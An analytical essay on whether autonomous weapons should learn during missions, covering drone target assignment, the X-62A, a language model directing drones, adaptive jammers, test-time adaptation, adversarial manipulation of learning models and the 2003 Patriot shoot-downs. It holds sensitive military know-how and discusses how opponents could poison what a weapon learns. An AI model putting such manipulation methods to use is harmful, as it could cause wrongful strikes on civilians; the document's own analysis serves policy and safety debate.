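The Golden Horde algorithms are not public, but a simplified example can show how a fixed program changes its mind about a target. Suppose a planner gives a radar a value of 10, a missile launcher 6 and a command vehicle 12. The program calculates each bomb's chance of hitting each target from its position:

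| | Radar (10) | Launcher (6) | Command vehicle (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb A | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Bomb B | 50% | 90% | 30% |

The program multiplies each value by the chance of a hit, adds the results for both bombs and picks the assignment with the highest total. At first the bombs have detected only the radar and the launcher. Sending A to the radar and B to the launcher scores 9 + 5.4 = 14.4, and the reverse scores 9.8, so A heads for the radar.

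Then the command vehicle comes into view. Sending A to the vehicle and B to the launcher scores 9.6 + 5.4 = 15, the highest score of any assignment, so A turns away from the radar. The values, the formula and the program are the same as at launch. If the planner had left command vehicles off the approved list, the program would have kept the first plan.

A frozen neural network can replan in the same way, using learned parameters instead of the planner's formula. Its training might have included thousands of situations in which a more valuable target appeared late. When this happens in flight, the network can respond with a turn that nobody programmed. A different image or a new message is enough to cause that turn, so a new plan is not evidence of online learning.

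A drone's recovery from a mistake can also wrongly suggest that it learned during the flight. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in western Ukraine in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle. The operators gave the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used its own camera to find the car. Light rain blurred the camera's view and sent the D4 off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself and reached the car. A fixed program could do the same once the lens cleared and the camera's view matched the stored pictures again, so the recovery does not show that the drone had learned to cope with rain.

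IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that works out where it is by comparing views of the ground with stored satellite images. If it gets lost, it can look for patterns such as crossroads to update its position, then either return home or fly on through the jamming. As with a navigation filter, the software does not need to change to produce a new position estimate.

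### The X-62A

The best-documented flights of learned controllers took place on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for testing. The controllers flew a full-sized fighter jet, although the X-62A is not a weapon and its fights were mock ones.

Developers uploaded their AI software to the aircraft in early December 2022 (DARPA, 2023) and flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December (The Aviationist, 2026). Within a year of the first installation, the agents (programs that control the aircraft) were flying simulated dogfights against a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights.

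People, not the aircraft, made the changes behind these figures, and they made them between flights. An official from one of the programmes told AFRL that developers trained the agents in simulations on powerful computers, updated them with data from each flight and could fly the new versions within hours. The official said the aircraft's safety trip system, which appears to work like a runtime monitor, made such quick changes possible without airworthiness problems.

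The published descriptions do not make clear whether any agent also adjusted its parameters in flight, though training before take-off and updating afterwards would make in-flight adjustment unnecessary. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that students at the Air Force Test Pilot School had flown its missile-evasion agents at more than 100 test points. According to a statement quoted by The Aviationist, the flights showed "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that behaviour learned in a simulator also worked on the real aircraft. This result supports the case for finishing training on the ground if the agents' parameters stayed fixed in flight, but if the agents kept learning in the air, it would be harder to tell how much of the result came from the simulator.

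### Language models that direct drones

In February 2026, the US company Scout AI (2026) released a video of a language model directing several aerial drones and a ground vehicle in California. A commander entered an objective. The model, Fury, wrote a plan and submitted it for approval, then gave each machine instructions in ordinary language. When one drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and planned their next actions. The company's release does not describe any warheads, but it mentions a "battle damage assessment", the military term for checking the effects of a strike.

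Scout AI says that Fury reads each machine's documentation and generates commands in the format that machine accepts, without modifying its flight controllers. If this is right, the autopilots kept their existing software and only their instructions changed. These details, and the claim that the machines followed no script, come from the company's account of its own demonstration.

The release does not specify whether Fury's learned parameters were frozen. In Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Collin Otis, a co-founder of the company, talks about shortening the cycle of data collection, training and testing, which suggests that the training happens between missions. The release also does not specify whether the commander had to approve each revised plan. Fury was supposed to operate under human supervision and within limits on timing, priorities and authority. But if it could send a drone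 to a place that the approved plan did not include, the practical importance of the original approval would depend on how strict those limits were.

A language model with frozen parameters can also change its behaviour during a mission. It works from a running text that may contain its orders, the reports from the drones and its own earlier plans. If an operator adds that blue lorries belong to friendly forces, the model may treat every blue lorry differently for the rest of the mission. Researchers call this in-context learning and do not count it as online learning. The effect disappears when someone clears the text. A false report in the text could also influence every later decision in the mission.

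Engineers can check after a mission whether a drone's model parameters changed in flight, but they can't tell by watching the drone. If the parameters changed, the parameter file's checksum will almost certainly differ from its value before the mission, and replaying the recorded inputs through the original model may produce different decisions. With a language model, the replay also has to reproduce any random sampling from the flight.

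## What would a weapon gain or risk by learning to recognise targets during a mission?

Some drones' trackers already do a limited kind of updating in flight by refreshing their stored picture of a vehicle as they approach it. The tracker takes each new picture from the part of the frame that best matches the stored one. If that match was slightly off-centre, the new picture contains a little less vehicle and a little more road, and the tracker then searches the next frame for that mixture.

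Suppose a drone is 500 metres from a vehicle 4 metres across and flying towards it at 100 km/h. With the camera from the earlier example, one pixel covers about 0.9 metres at that distance. The tracker updates its picture of the target ten times a second, with an error of a tenth of a pixel each time. If the errors fall randomly to the left and right, they mostly cancel, and the aim point has typically moved about 0.7 metres by impact. If they all fall on the same side, perhaps because the vehicle is passing a high-contrast fence, the aim point leaves the vehicle after about two and a half seconds. The tracker may still find excellent matches after that, because it is now following the fence.

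Designers can limit drift in the aim point by keeping the original picture of the target and rejecting any new one that differs too much from it. But a strict check also rejects real changes, such as the vehicle turning side-on, because the tracker has no independent way to tell a turning vehicle from a drifting aim point.

Learning to recognise targets during a mission would change how a weapon classified every object it met afterwards, whereas a tracker's mistake affects one object for a few seconds. The weapon would also have to learn from its own classifications.

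### The case for learning

A frozen model works best on images that resemble its training data. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and what the model meets in use, can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) cites a standard image classifier that correctly classified 76.1% of ordinary photographs, but only 18% of photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and bad weather. The paper adds that developers can't feasibly train a model on every combination of conditions it might meet.

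Some of these changes are deliberate. An army can repaint its vehicles, cover them with nets or build new decoys. Every copy of a frozen model has the same weaknesses, so a net that hides a tank from one munition hides it from the whole stock until engineers update the model. Other changes are unintentional, such as dust collecting on a lens or sunlight heating the ground until it is as warm as an engine.

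Engineers can't correct a weapon's target-recognition model during a mission if jamming has cut the link or if the weapon has no radio, like some variants of Russia's V2U. On a flight of several hours, a fixed model may misjudge the hundredth vehicle in the same way as the first.

Learning might also protect civilians. If a local type of farm vehicle looks like a rocket launcher from above, a frozen model could mistake every one for a target. A weapon that could learn from observing several of them ploughing fields might stop making this mistake.

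### Learning in electronic warfare

The strongest military example comes from electronic warfare, where for more than a decade armed forces have sought systems that learn. A conventional aircraft jammer carries a library of known radars, with a prepared signal to counter each. When it identifies a radar, it transmits the matching signal. Couture (2026), in *Realizing cognitive EW in a single VPX slot*, writes that such a system would have no countermeasure for an unfamiliar waveform. His employer supplies electronics meant to solve this problem, but DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, describes much the same weakness.

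In 2012, DARPA invited proposals for a jammer that could learn to counter new radars automatically, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012). The jammer would pick out the unfamiliar signal, work out what threat the radar posed, and create and transmit a countermeasure. It would then observe the radar's behaviour to check whether the countermeasure had worked.

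This last step gives the jammer something to learn from. Suppose three possible responses work against a new radar 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, but the jammer does not know which is which. If it tries each one ten times, it will see about two, five and eight successes, and can then mostly use the best. At one attempt per second, the trials take half a minute. Chakour describes an algorithm that used this kind of trial and error to learn to jam a transmitter. It did not know the transmitter's strategy in advance, and it kept up when the strategy changed.

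BAE Systems' manager for the programme said the company had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, according to Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*. Defense One's *EW defense moves closer to reality* (2016) reports that DARPA then gave BAE another $13.3 million for a third phase. In 2017, the DARPA manager Paul Tilghman predicted in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that such systems would be available in five to ten years.

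Armed forces disclose little about their jammers, so it is hard to know whether any of this kind are now in service. In March 2026, staff of the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing were still validating and verifying the threat libraries that its aircraft carry, according to DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026).

Learning is not always the best approach, even for jamming. Chakour describes a jammer that uses a set of rules to help choose its response, and reports that it suits real-time use better than some online learning methods. Opponents can also adapt. India is developing a jammer to counter radios that use AI to avoid interference, and it must cope with radios that change frequency up to 2,000 times a second (The Tribune's *DRDO develops jammer to counter AI-enabled ‘smart’ radios*).

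Tilghman considered electronic warfare a good place for AI partly because "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system". He also argued that a bad decision does little harm because the system can correct it almost immediately. Neither point applies to a munition choosing what to hit. The imaginary jammer made 30 attempts in half a minute and saw the result of each, but a munition destroys itself on its first attempt.

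### Test-time adaptation

The closest civilian research is on test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts to unlabelled data while in use. The model receives images without the right answers.

Early researchers found two ways to do without those answers. Sun and colleagues gave the model an extra task for which the software already had the answer, such as working out how far the software had rotated an image. *Billet Number Recognition Based on Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains that the model must also be trained on this task during its original training. TENT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this requirement by increasing the model's confidence in its answers.

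Many neural networks contain layers that rescale their internal values using averages and spreads calculated from the training data. Fog lowers contrast, so these statistics no longer fit the images. The TENT method recalculates them from a batch of current images, then adjusts a small set of learned parameters to make the model's answers more certain. If the model gives a 60% chance that an object is a tank and 40% that it is a lorry, the update might move this to 70% and 30%. This helps if the object is a tank, but strengthens the mistake if it is a lorry.

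An older experiment shows how much can go wrong. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), a model trained on photographs identified 99.7% of them correctly, then processed paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn.

| Method | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on photographs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.9% | 99.7% |
| Recalculated statistics only | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| TENT, one update step | 44.7% | 97.6% |
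| TENT, ten update steps | 20.2% | 62.6% |

With ten steps, the model did much worse on the new material and lost much of its original ability, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Recalculating the statistics without changing any learned parameters worked best on the sketches.

TENT did better in a study by Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They degraded small photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, snow and blur, at five levels of severity, and tested 10,000 images in each of the 75 conditions. TENT improved average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. At the highest severity, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. Recalculating the statistics alone gave 12.2 of the 13.3 points, so most of the benefit again did not require changing learned parameters.

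Adaptation reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, depending on the method. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original model was already right at least 90% of the time. A weapon that adapted all the time would therefore risk losing accuracy even when nothing important had changed.

The images also arrived in batches of 200, with many kinds of object in each. A drone's camera can record 200 frames in under seven seconds, but they may all show the same vehicle against the same field. Statistics calculated from such a batch would describe that scene and might fit the next one badly.

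#### Long missions and short deadlines

Guha Majumdar and Saha found no sign of collapse over 256 consecutive batches. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) explain in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that, over longer periods, errors can build up until a model assigns every input to one of a few classes. One test on which TENT is known to collapse has 750,000 images, equivalent to about seven hours of video at 30 frames a second. Errors therefore have the most time to build up on long missions, which also offer the most opportunity to learn.

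The simplest remedy is to restore the original model at fixed intervals, for example every 1,000 updates, but this also discards anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues instead monitor how concentrated the model's answers are in a few categories. When concentration rises above its long-term level, they reset some of the layers, starting with those nearest the output. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on a particularly difficult test. On a battlefield, however, concentrated answers may be correct. A munition that flew from a busy town to a column of tanks should suddenly classify most objects as tanks, and a reset then could remove useful learning.

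Adaptation also takes time. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods in 240 combinations of image damage and time limit. The method that most often came first without a time limit lost in 211 of them. If images arrive at a fixed rate and adaptation makes a model miss half of them, its accuracy on the rest has to double for it to get as many right as it would without adapting. An interceptor has no time to adapt in its last second, though a loitering munition circling at a distance may have enough.

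### Missing feedback

An adaptive autopilot can measure its errors with its motion sensors, but a weapon that identifies a vehicle as a tank rarely receives data showing whether the identification was correct.

A hypothetical munition flies over 1,000 objects, ten of which are targets. Its model detects 90% of targets and mistakes 2% of other objects for targets, so it correctly labels nine targets and wrongly labels about 20 of the 990 other objects as targets. If it then learns from its own labels, about 69% of the objects it learns from as targets are not targets.

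The model is fairly good by ordinary standards. The trouble comes from the rarity of targets:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct target labels | False target labels | Share of target labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 2% |

Guha Majumdar and Saha used photographs from a collection with ten equally common classes, so their results are weak evidence about a search in which 99% of objects are not targets.

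A model that learns from its own false labels can produce more of them. If this raised its false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, and it detected nine of the ten targets among the next 1,000 objects, it would also label about 40 harmless objects as targets. About 81% of its new examples of targets would then be wrong. The missed target would count as an example of a harmless object, although it would probably be the best camouflaged of the ten and therefore the most useful to learn from.

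Designers could let the munition learn only from high-confidence identifications. If this reduced detection to 60% and false alarms to 0.2%, it would collect six correct examples and two false ones. But the six would be targets it already recognised easily. Guha Majumdar and Saha observed something similar when they tested a method that discards uncertain images. The average difference in accuracy between this method and recalculating the statistics alone was only 0.09 percentage points.

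A munition can get some feedback before it strikes. It can classify an object from two kilometres away, fly closer and classify it again, then use the second answer to correct the first. It can also compare a camera image with a heat image. It could learn from these checks that a certain shape seen from a distance is usually a lorry. The checks are less useful if the object looks like a target from every angle and to every sensor, as a good decoy does.

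An expendable weapon is destroyed in its strike, so it cannot learn from the result. Another munition could record the explosion and relay the data, but a destroyed bus and a destroyed troop carrier may look similar from the air. If the system counted every hit as a success, it would learn from a mistaken strike on a bus that buses were good targets. An operator could supply the correct identification over a datalink, but could also use that link to check the target before the attack.

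Robots that learn to move have an easier problem than weapons that learn to recognise targets. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) tested two methods guided by a critic, a second model that estimates how well the robot's actions will turn out. The researchers exposed the control policy of a simulated or real robot to increasingly severe disturbances, then returned the robot to flat ground. With both methods, the policy immediately performed as well as a version that had never adapted, so there was no sign of forgetting. A critic for target recognition would have to estimate whether an identification was right, and if it could do this reliably, it would be better to use the critic itself as the recognition model.

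### Manipulation by an opponent

A decoy that fools a frozen model may waste one munition, but if the model is learning, the decoy may also change how the model classifies other objects. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes models that adapt to each batch of images before giving their answers for that batch, so one image can affect the answer for another.

If a weapon learned to recognise targets during a mission, an opponent who controlled part of its sensor input might train it to ignore real targets, or to attack objects it would previously have left alone. The second outcome would be worse if those objects were civilian. The opponent might also try to make the weapon's target recognition unreliable in general, which requires less precise control of the input.

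Manipulating what a weapon learns would be difficult in practice. The opponent would have to know or guess how the weapon learns, would usually be unable to see whether the manipulation had worked, and might have to repeat it for every munition, whereas a trick that defeats a frozen model works on every copy. Learning could therefore make some attacks harder to repeat but the worst ones more harmful. If munitions shared what they learned over a network, the opponent would no longer have to influence each one separately.

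Engineers who retrain a model on battlefield recordings also face manipulation, because an opponent can stage scenes for the cameras. But people can compare those recordings with other intelligence, remove suspicious ones and test the new model on images the opponent did not influence, while a munition learning alone has only what its own sensors record.

### Updating between missions

The alternative is to retrain the model between missions, when people can label the recordings to supply the right answers the model lacks in flight. The main disadvantage is delay.

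In electronic warfare, the delay in responding to a new threat has shrunk. Under the older approach, a response to a new signal took months, according to DSIAC's *AI and Machine Learning Enable Tactical Cognitive EW for the Soldier* (2016). DVIDS's *NAWCWD engineers turned a threat simulator into an offensive electronic attack weapon* (2026) reports that US Navy engineers can now reprogram a jammer called Angry Kitten within days when an opponent changes its radar tactics. The commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing once called an update within three hours a "moonshot", but by June 2024 he considered it within reach (Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). Updating a model that recognises vehicles may take longer, because someone has to obtain and label images of any new camouflage.

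A calculation with invented figures shows how the delay before an update affects the choice of whether to let munitions learn in flight. An army launches 50 munitions a day. Every 60 days, its opponent introduces new camouflage, which cuts the hit rate from 80% to 40% until the next update. Learning in flight would raise the rate to 60%, but would also increase attacks on wrong objects from one in 1,000 flights to one in 100. The munitions would learn on every flight, including those after the update.

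| Time needed for an update | Extra hits from learning, per 60 days | Extra attacks on wrong objects, per 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 | 27 |
| 3 days | 30 | 27 |
| 30 days | 300 | 27 |

Some commanders might accept the exchange if the delay were 30 days, at least far from civilians, but it would be indefensible if the delay were three hours. The army could reduce the harm by allowing learning only until an update let the weapon recognise the new camouflage, but someone would have to notice the camouflage first, and by then engineers could already be working on the update. The rate of attacks on wrong objects is the least certain figure, because a model that changes in flight is hard to test.

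Even a fast update would come too late for some weapons. A ship under missile attack may face a new type of decoy and be lost within minutes if its interceptors chase it. There may be no civilians nearby for a mistake to harm, but each interceptor sees the decoy for only a few seconds, which leaves little time to learn. The ship's radar and computers can track the whole attack, compare the results of several shots and send later interceptors better instructions, without any interceptor changing its recognition model.

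Learning on board would be most useful to a weapon that spends days out of contact, in a place where civilians are rare and the enemy's equipment changes quickly. An armed underwater vehicle might fit this description. It could record many unfamiliar ships, but without contact nobody could tell it which were warships, so it would have to label the recordings itself to learn from them. It could instead save the recordings for its return and not attack unfamiliar ships in the meantime. It would miss some targets but would not have to rely on its own labels.

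## Does fixed software make a weapon predictable?

A weapon can be predictable in two senses. It is repeatable if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and foreseeable if the user can tell before launch what it will strike, where and when. Fixed software generally makes a weapon repeatable, but that isn't enough to make it foreseeable. For example, a munition with a frozen recognition model can't learn from its own wrong labels, yet the person who launches it may still not know what it will hit.

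The behaviour of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, is repeatable but not very foreseeable. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how the Harpy flies to an area its operators chose and listens for radar signals in preset frequency bands. It can stay airborne for nine hours. If it detects a match, it dives on the source, and if the radar switches off, it can return to its search. The same signals at the same times would produce the same attack, but the operators don't know which crew will switch on its radar first, or when.

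A weapon with fixed rules can also be highly foreseeable. In 1979, the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that listened for hostile submarines and released a homing torpedo at them. Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Nobody could know when a submarine would pass, but the Navy could be fairly sure what the torpedo would hit. That confidence depended on where the Navy laid the mines as well as on the software.

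Bode and Watts use a slightly different pair of terms, taken from Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). Technical predictability is how closely a system's accuracy and reliability match its test results, and operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. Technical predictability requires more than repeatability. A frozen model always produces the same output for the same image, but it may perform much worse on kinds of images that weren't in the tests.

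### The same software over a larger area

Suppose a loitering munition has a frozen recogniser that would accept some harmless objects as targets, on average 0.02 per square kilometre, or one in every 50 km². If these false targets are scattered independently, the chance of meeting at least one is

1 − e^(−0.02 × area in km²)

| Area searched | Expected false targets | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
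| 1 km² | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 km² | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50 km² | 1 | 63% |
| 160 km² | 3.2 | 96% |

The area in the last row is roughly what the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could search. The recogniser is the same in every row and has learned nothing. The only change is that it encounters more false targets as the search area grows.

The munition might find a real target first. If there are 0.08 real targets per km², four times the density of false ones, a munition searching 50 km² will almost certainly attack something, and the chance that it attacks a harmless object is about 20%. If the enemy has withdrawn, that chance returns to 63%. To predict the result, the user therefore has to know both whether the enemy is still there and how often the recogniser makes mistakes.

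Longer flights have much the same effect as larger areas when vehicles are moving. If an average of 0.05 new false targets drive into a square kilometre each hour, the chance of meeting at least one rises from 2% to 27% over six hours. The chance also rises with the number of munitions. If 20 munitions each search a different square kilometre, the chance that at least one meets a false target is 33%.

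False targets probably cluster in practice. If they always came in groups of five, such as farm machines parked together, at the same average density, the chance for 50 km² would fall to 18%. But a user who unknowingly drew the search area around one of these groups would almost certainly send the munition towards a false target.

### Unpredictability in loitering munitions

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and studied how armed forces used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They argue that operators can often launch one without knowing exactly where or when it will attack, and that this uncertainty increases with the area and duration of the flight. They give a maximum range of 10 km for the Switchblade 300 and 40 km for the Lancet-3, so the Lancet-3 can reach sixteen times the area. Among the weapons used in Ukraine, maximum flight times run from 15 minutes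 for the Switchblade 300 to six hours for the Phoenix Ghost.

Cities make the problem worse because they are hard to model and contain many things that were not in the tests. Bode and Watts point out that a commander has to predict the effects of an attack to judge whether it is lawful.

They found references to AI in only two of the 24 weapons, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, so most of the unpredictability they describe probably comes from weapons that follow fixed rules. They recommend banning machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions, but that alone would not affect a rule-based weapon with a very large search area. Their proposed limits on area, duration, surroundings and target types address that problem more directly.

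The study relies on public information, and Bode and Watts could not verify how armed forces operate these weapons. Manufacturers advertise most of them as requiring an operator to approve each strike. If the operator checks every object carefully, a larger search area need not lead to more mistaken attacks. Bode and Watts doubt that operators can always do this under pressure, and cite the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, as one example.

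### The Patriot incidents of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they responded to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were "very broad" because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its identification equipment did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The soldiers saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, had about a minute to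 decide, and fired.

Nothing in the summary suggests that the classification software malfunctioned. It applied its preset criteria and would presumably have classified any other silent aircraft on the same path the same way. The board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. It also listed the rules of engagement, crew training, aircraft routes and the battery's poor communications among the contributory factors. If the soldiers had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

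In a second incident, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an assessment for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

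The same two losses amount to roughly one per 20,000 coalition flights, based on a total of 41,000 flights given by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense. With about 60 Patriot units in the region, the Board estimates that units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very improbable failures could cause deaths. The search-area calculation applies here too, with observations in place of square kilometres. If one observation in a million led to a mistaken launch, three million observations would give a 95% chance of at least one such launch.

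The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. But it described the operating protocol as largely automatic and said operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. Hawley reports that earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but that this information did not reach operator training. Testers could therefore have foreseen this kind of error, even though the soldiers using the system could not.

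Letting the software learn during the war might not have helped. Because the Tornado did not answer the identification signal, the battery had no reliable label marking it as friendly. The official recommendations were mostly about people and airspace. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification equipment, more operator control and safe return corridors for aircraft. An Army briefing similarly recommended manual operation and safe areas, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

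Soldiers decided to fire in the Tornado case, so it is not an example of a weapon acting alone. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents. But the inquiry's findings are good evidence that preset criteria can contribute to deaths when conditions differ from those the designers had in mind.

### Frozen models in unfamiliar surroundings

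The search-area calculation assumed that the user knew the density of false targets. For a trained model, a distribution shift can change that density. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

Researchers have measured similar failures in civilian models. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on thermal images from several collections. On one collection, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on images from that collection, but 76% were false when it had trained on images from elsewhere. The number of false detections per correct one was about 100 times higher in the second case. Misplaced and inconsistent labels, which the paper also found in the data, may explain part of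 the difference.

Some failures began in the camera, because thermal cameras often adjust their contrast automatically. After a sudden change in contrast, the detector could lose a drone and fail to find it again. An automatic adjustment elsewhere in a weapon can therefore change what the weapon recognises, even if its recognition model is frozen.

The size of the accuracy loss depends on the model. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors that search for landmines in images from aerial and ground vehicles. Every detector lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but some kept much more of their original accuracy than others. A model's design seemed to matter more than its size, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer in a new place.

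These tests imply that a search area chosen for one place may be too large for another, though they don't give an error rate for any fielded weapon. If unfamiliar terrain raised the density of false targets from 0.02 to 0.2 per km², the chance of meeting one in a square kilometre would rise from 2% to 18%. To bring the chance back to 2%, the user would have to know that the density had changed and then cut the area to a tenth of a square kilometre.

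Engineers can reduce the problem without letting the model learn in flight. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained vehicle detectors on artificial aerial pictures that resembled the new location. This improved a standard measure of detection by 4–23% compared with training only on the original location. Engineers could freeze a model trained this way before use.

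A fixed monitor could also warn that the images no longer resemble the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies such monitors, including how quickly they respond, which matters because a small aircraft may have little computing power. In a weapon, the warning could trigger an order to break off the attack. But the monitor would not detect every mistake, because a recogniser can also misclassify an object that resembles its training data.

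### When adaptation makes flight more consistent

Changing a weapon's settings in flight can sometimes make its behaviour more foreseeable. The rolling missile in the earlier example has an autopilot that multiplies each roll command by a gain of 1. If the fins can be up to 30% more or less effective than designed, missiles with the weakest fins will settle at 70% of the commanded roll rate and those with the strongest at 130%. An adaptive autopilot could find a gain of about 1.43 for the weakest fins and 0.77 for the strongest, so that all the missiles would roll at nearly the commanded rate even though their gains would differ.

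The designers could limit the gain to between 0.7 and 1.5. This range includes the correct gain, but noise or a fault could still push the gain to the wrong limit. A missile with strong fins and a gain of 1.5 would roll at 195% of the commanded rate, compared with 130% with the fixed gain. In this example, bounded adaptation makes most flights more consistent but the worst possible flight worse. Designers can set tighter bounds, add a fixed controller underneath, or use a robust fixed autopilot if that is accurate enough.

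If JDAM's adaptive autopilot works as intended, the user can be more confident about where the bomb will land.

### What online learning adds

A recognition model that keeps learning during flight adds a source of variation that was absent when engineers tested the weapon. Bode and Watts quote Holland Michel's warning that a system that adjusts itself during a mission may acquire new, untested behaviours. Two munitions with identical software could classify the same lorry differently because they had flown over different roads.

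A fixed update rule keeps a weapon that learns during flight repeatable, but before launch the user doesn't know which images the weapon will record or what model they will produce. Even with a frozen model, the user is uncertain about which objects the weapon will meet. Online learning adds uncertainty about how the weapon will classify them.

Learning during flight could make a weapon less predictable even if the average chance of meeting a false target stayed the same. Suppose the density of false targets is 0.02 per km² for a frozen model. Learning halves it to 0.01 in nine flights out of ten, but in the tenth the munition learns something wrong and the density rises to 0.5. Over 10 km², the average chance of meeting a false target is about 18% with or without learning. But in the bad flight it is over 99%, and the user can't tell beforehand which flight that will be.

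Cutting the area to 1 km² reduces the chance to 2% for the frozen model, but only to about 5% for the learning one. Limits on area still help, but they protect less well against a rare, severe change in the model. If learning reliably reduced errors in every flight, the learning model would do better in this comparison, but testers would find that hard to establish.

### Matching limits to the source of the problem

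No single limit makes a weapon foreseeable, because each addresses a different cause.

| Source of unpredictability | Most direct limit | What the limit leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition changes after testing | Frozen parameters | Mistakes the model already makes |
| Fins or body differ from the design | Bounded adaptation, or a robust fixed autopilot | Choice of the wrong target |
| The weapon meets many objects | Limits on area, time and number of weapons | Mistakes about each object |
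| Target criteria include harmless objects | Narrower target types | Objects that closely resemble the remaining types |
| Surroundings differ from the training data | Use only in tested conditions | Changes that nobody notices |

Limits on target type can be as effective as limits on area. Suppose 0.015 of the 0.02 false targets per km² are lorries that the recogniser mistakes for missile launchers. If the user removes missile launchers from the approved list, the chance of meeting a false target in 50 km² falls from 63% to 22%. The munition will also ignore real launchers, so the user has to decide whether attacking them is worth the extra risk.

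A small area can also reduce the need to supervise every attack. Work describes a US bomb that releases 40 small warheads. Each can select an armoured vehicle within a group that a person has chosen. He argues that requiring 40 operators to approve the attacks in the few seconds available would be impractical. In the basic case, the warheads cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 km². At the density in the example, the chance that this area contains a false target is about 0.14%.

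Requirements proposed in the treaty debate would have users anticipate a weapon's effects. A ban on learning in flight would meet only part of these requirements, because a user who sends a weapon with fixed software to search 50 km² for six hours may know exactly which software it carries and still be unable to anticipate what it will attack.

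## When must a weapon that changes be reviewed again?

Many states are legally required to carry out an assessment, called a weapons review, before they field a new weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

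More than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine, are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since before the protocol existed. Public evidence of reviews exists for only a handful of states, too few to show that customary law requires reviews by states outside the treaty.

The protocol doesn't prescribe a review procedure. Reviewers generally examine the weapon's design, test results and intended use, and decide whether its normal use would be lawful. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, because soldiers could use almost any weapon unlawfully. The normal use of an artillery shell is easy to describe, and the description still holds years later. If a weapon learns during flight, the description of its normal use may be wrong by the time it attacks.

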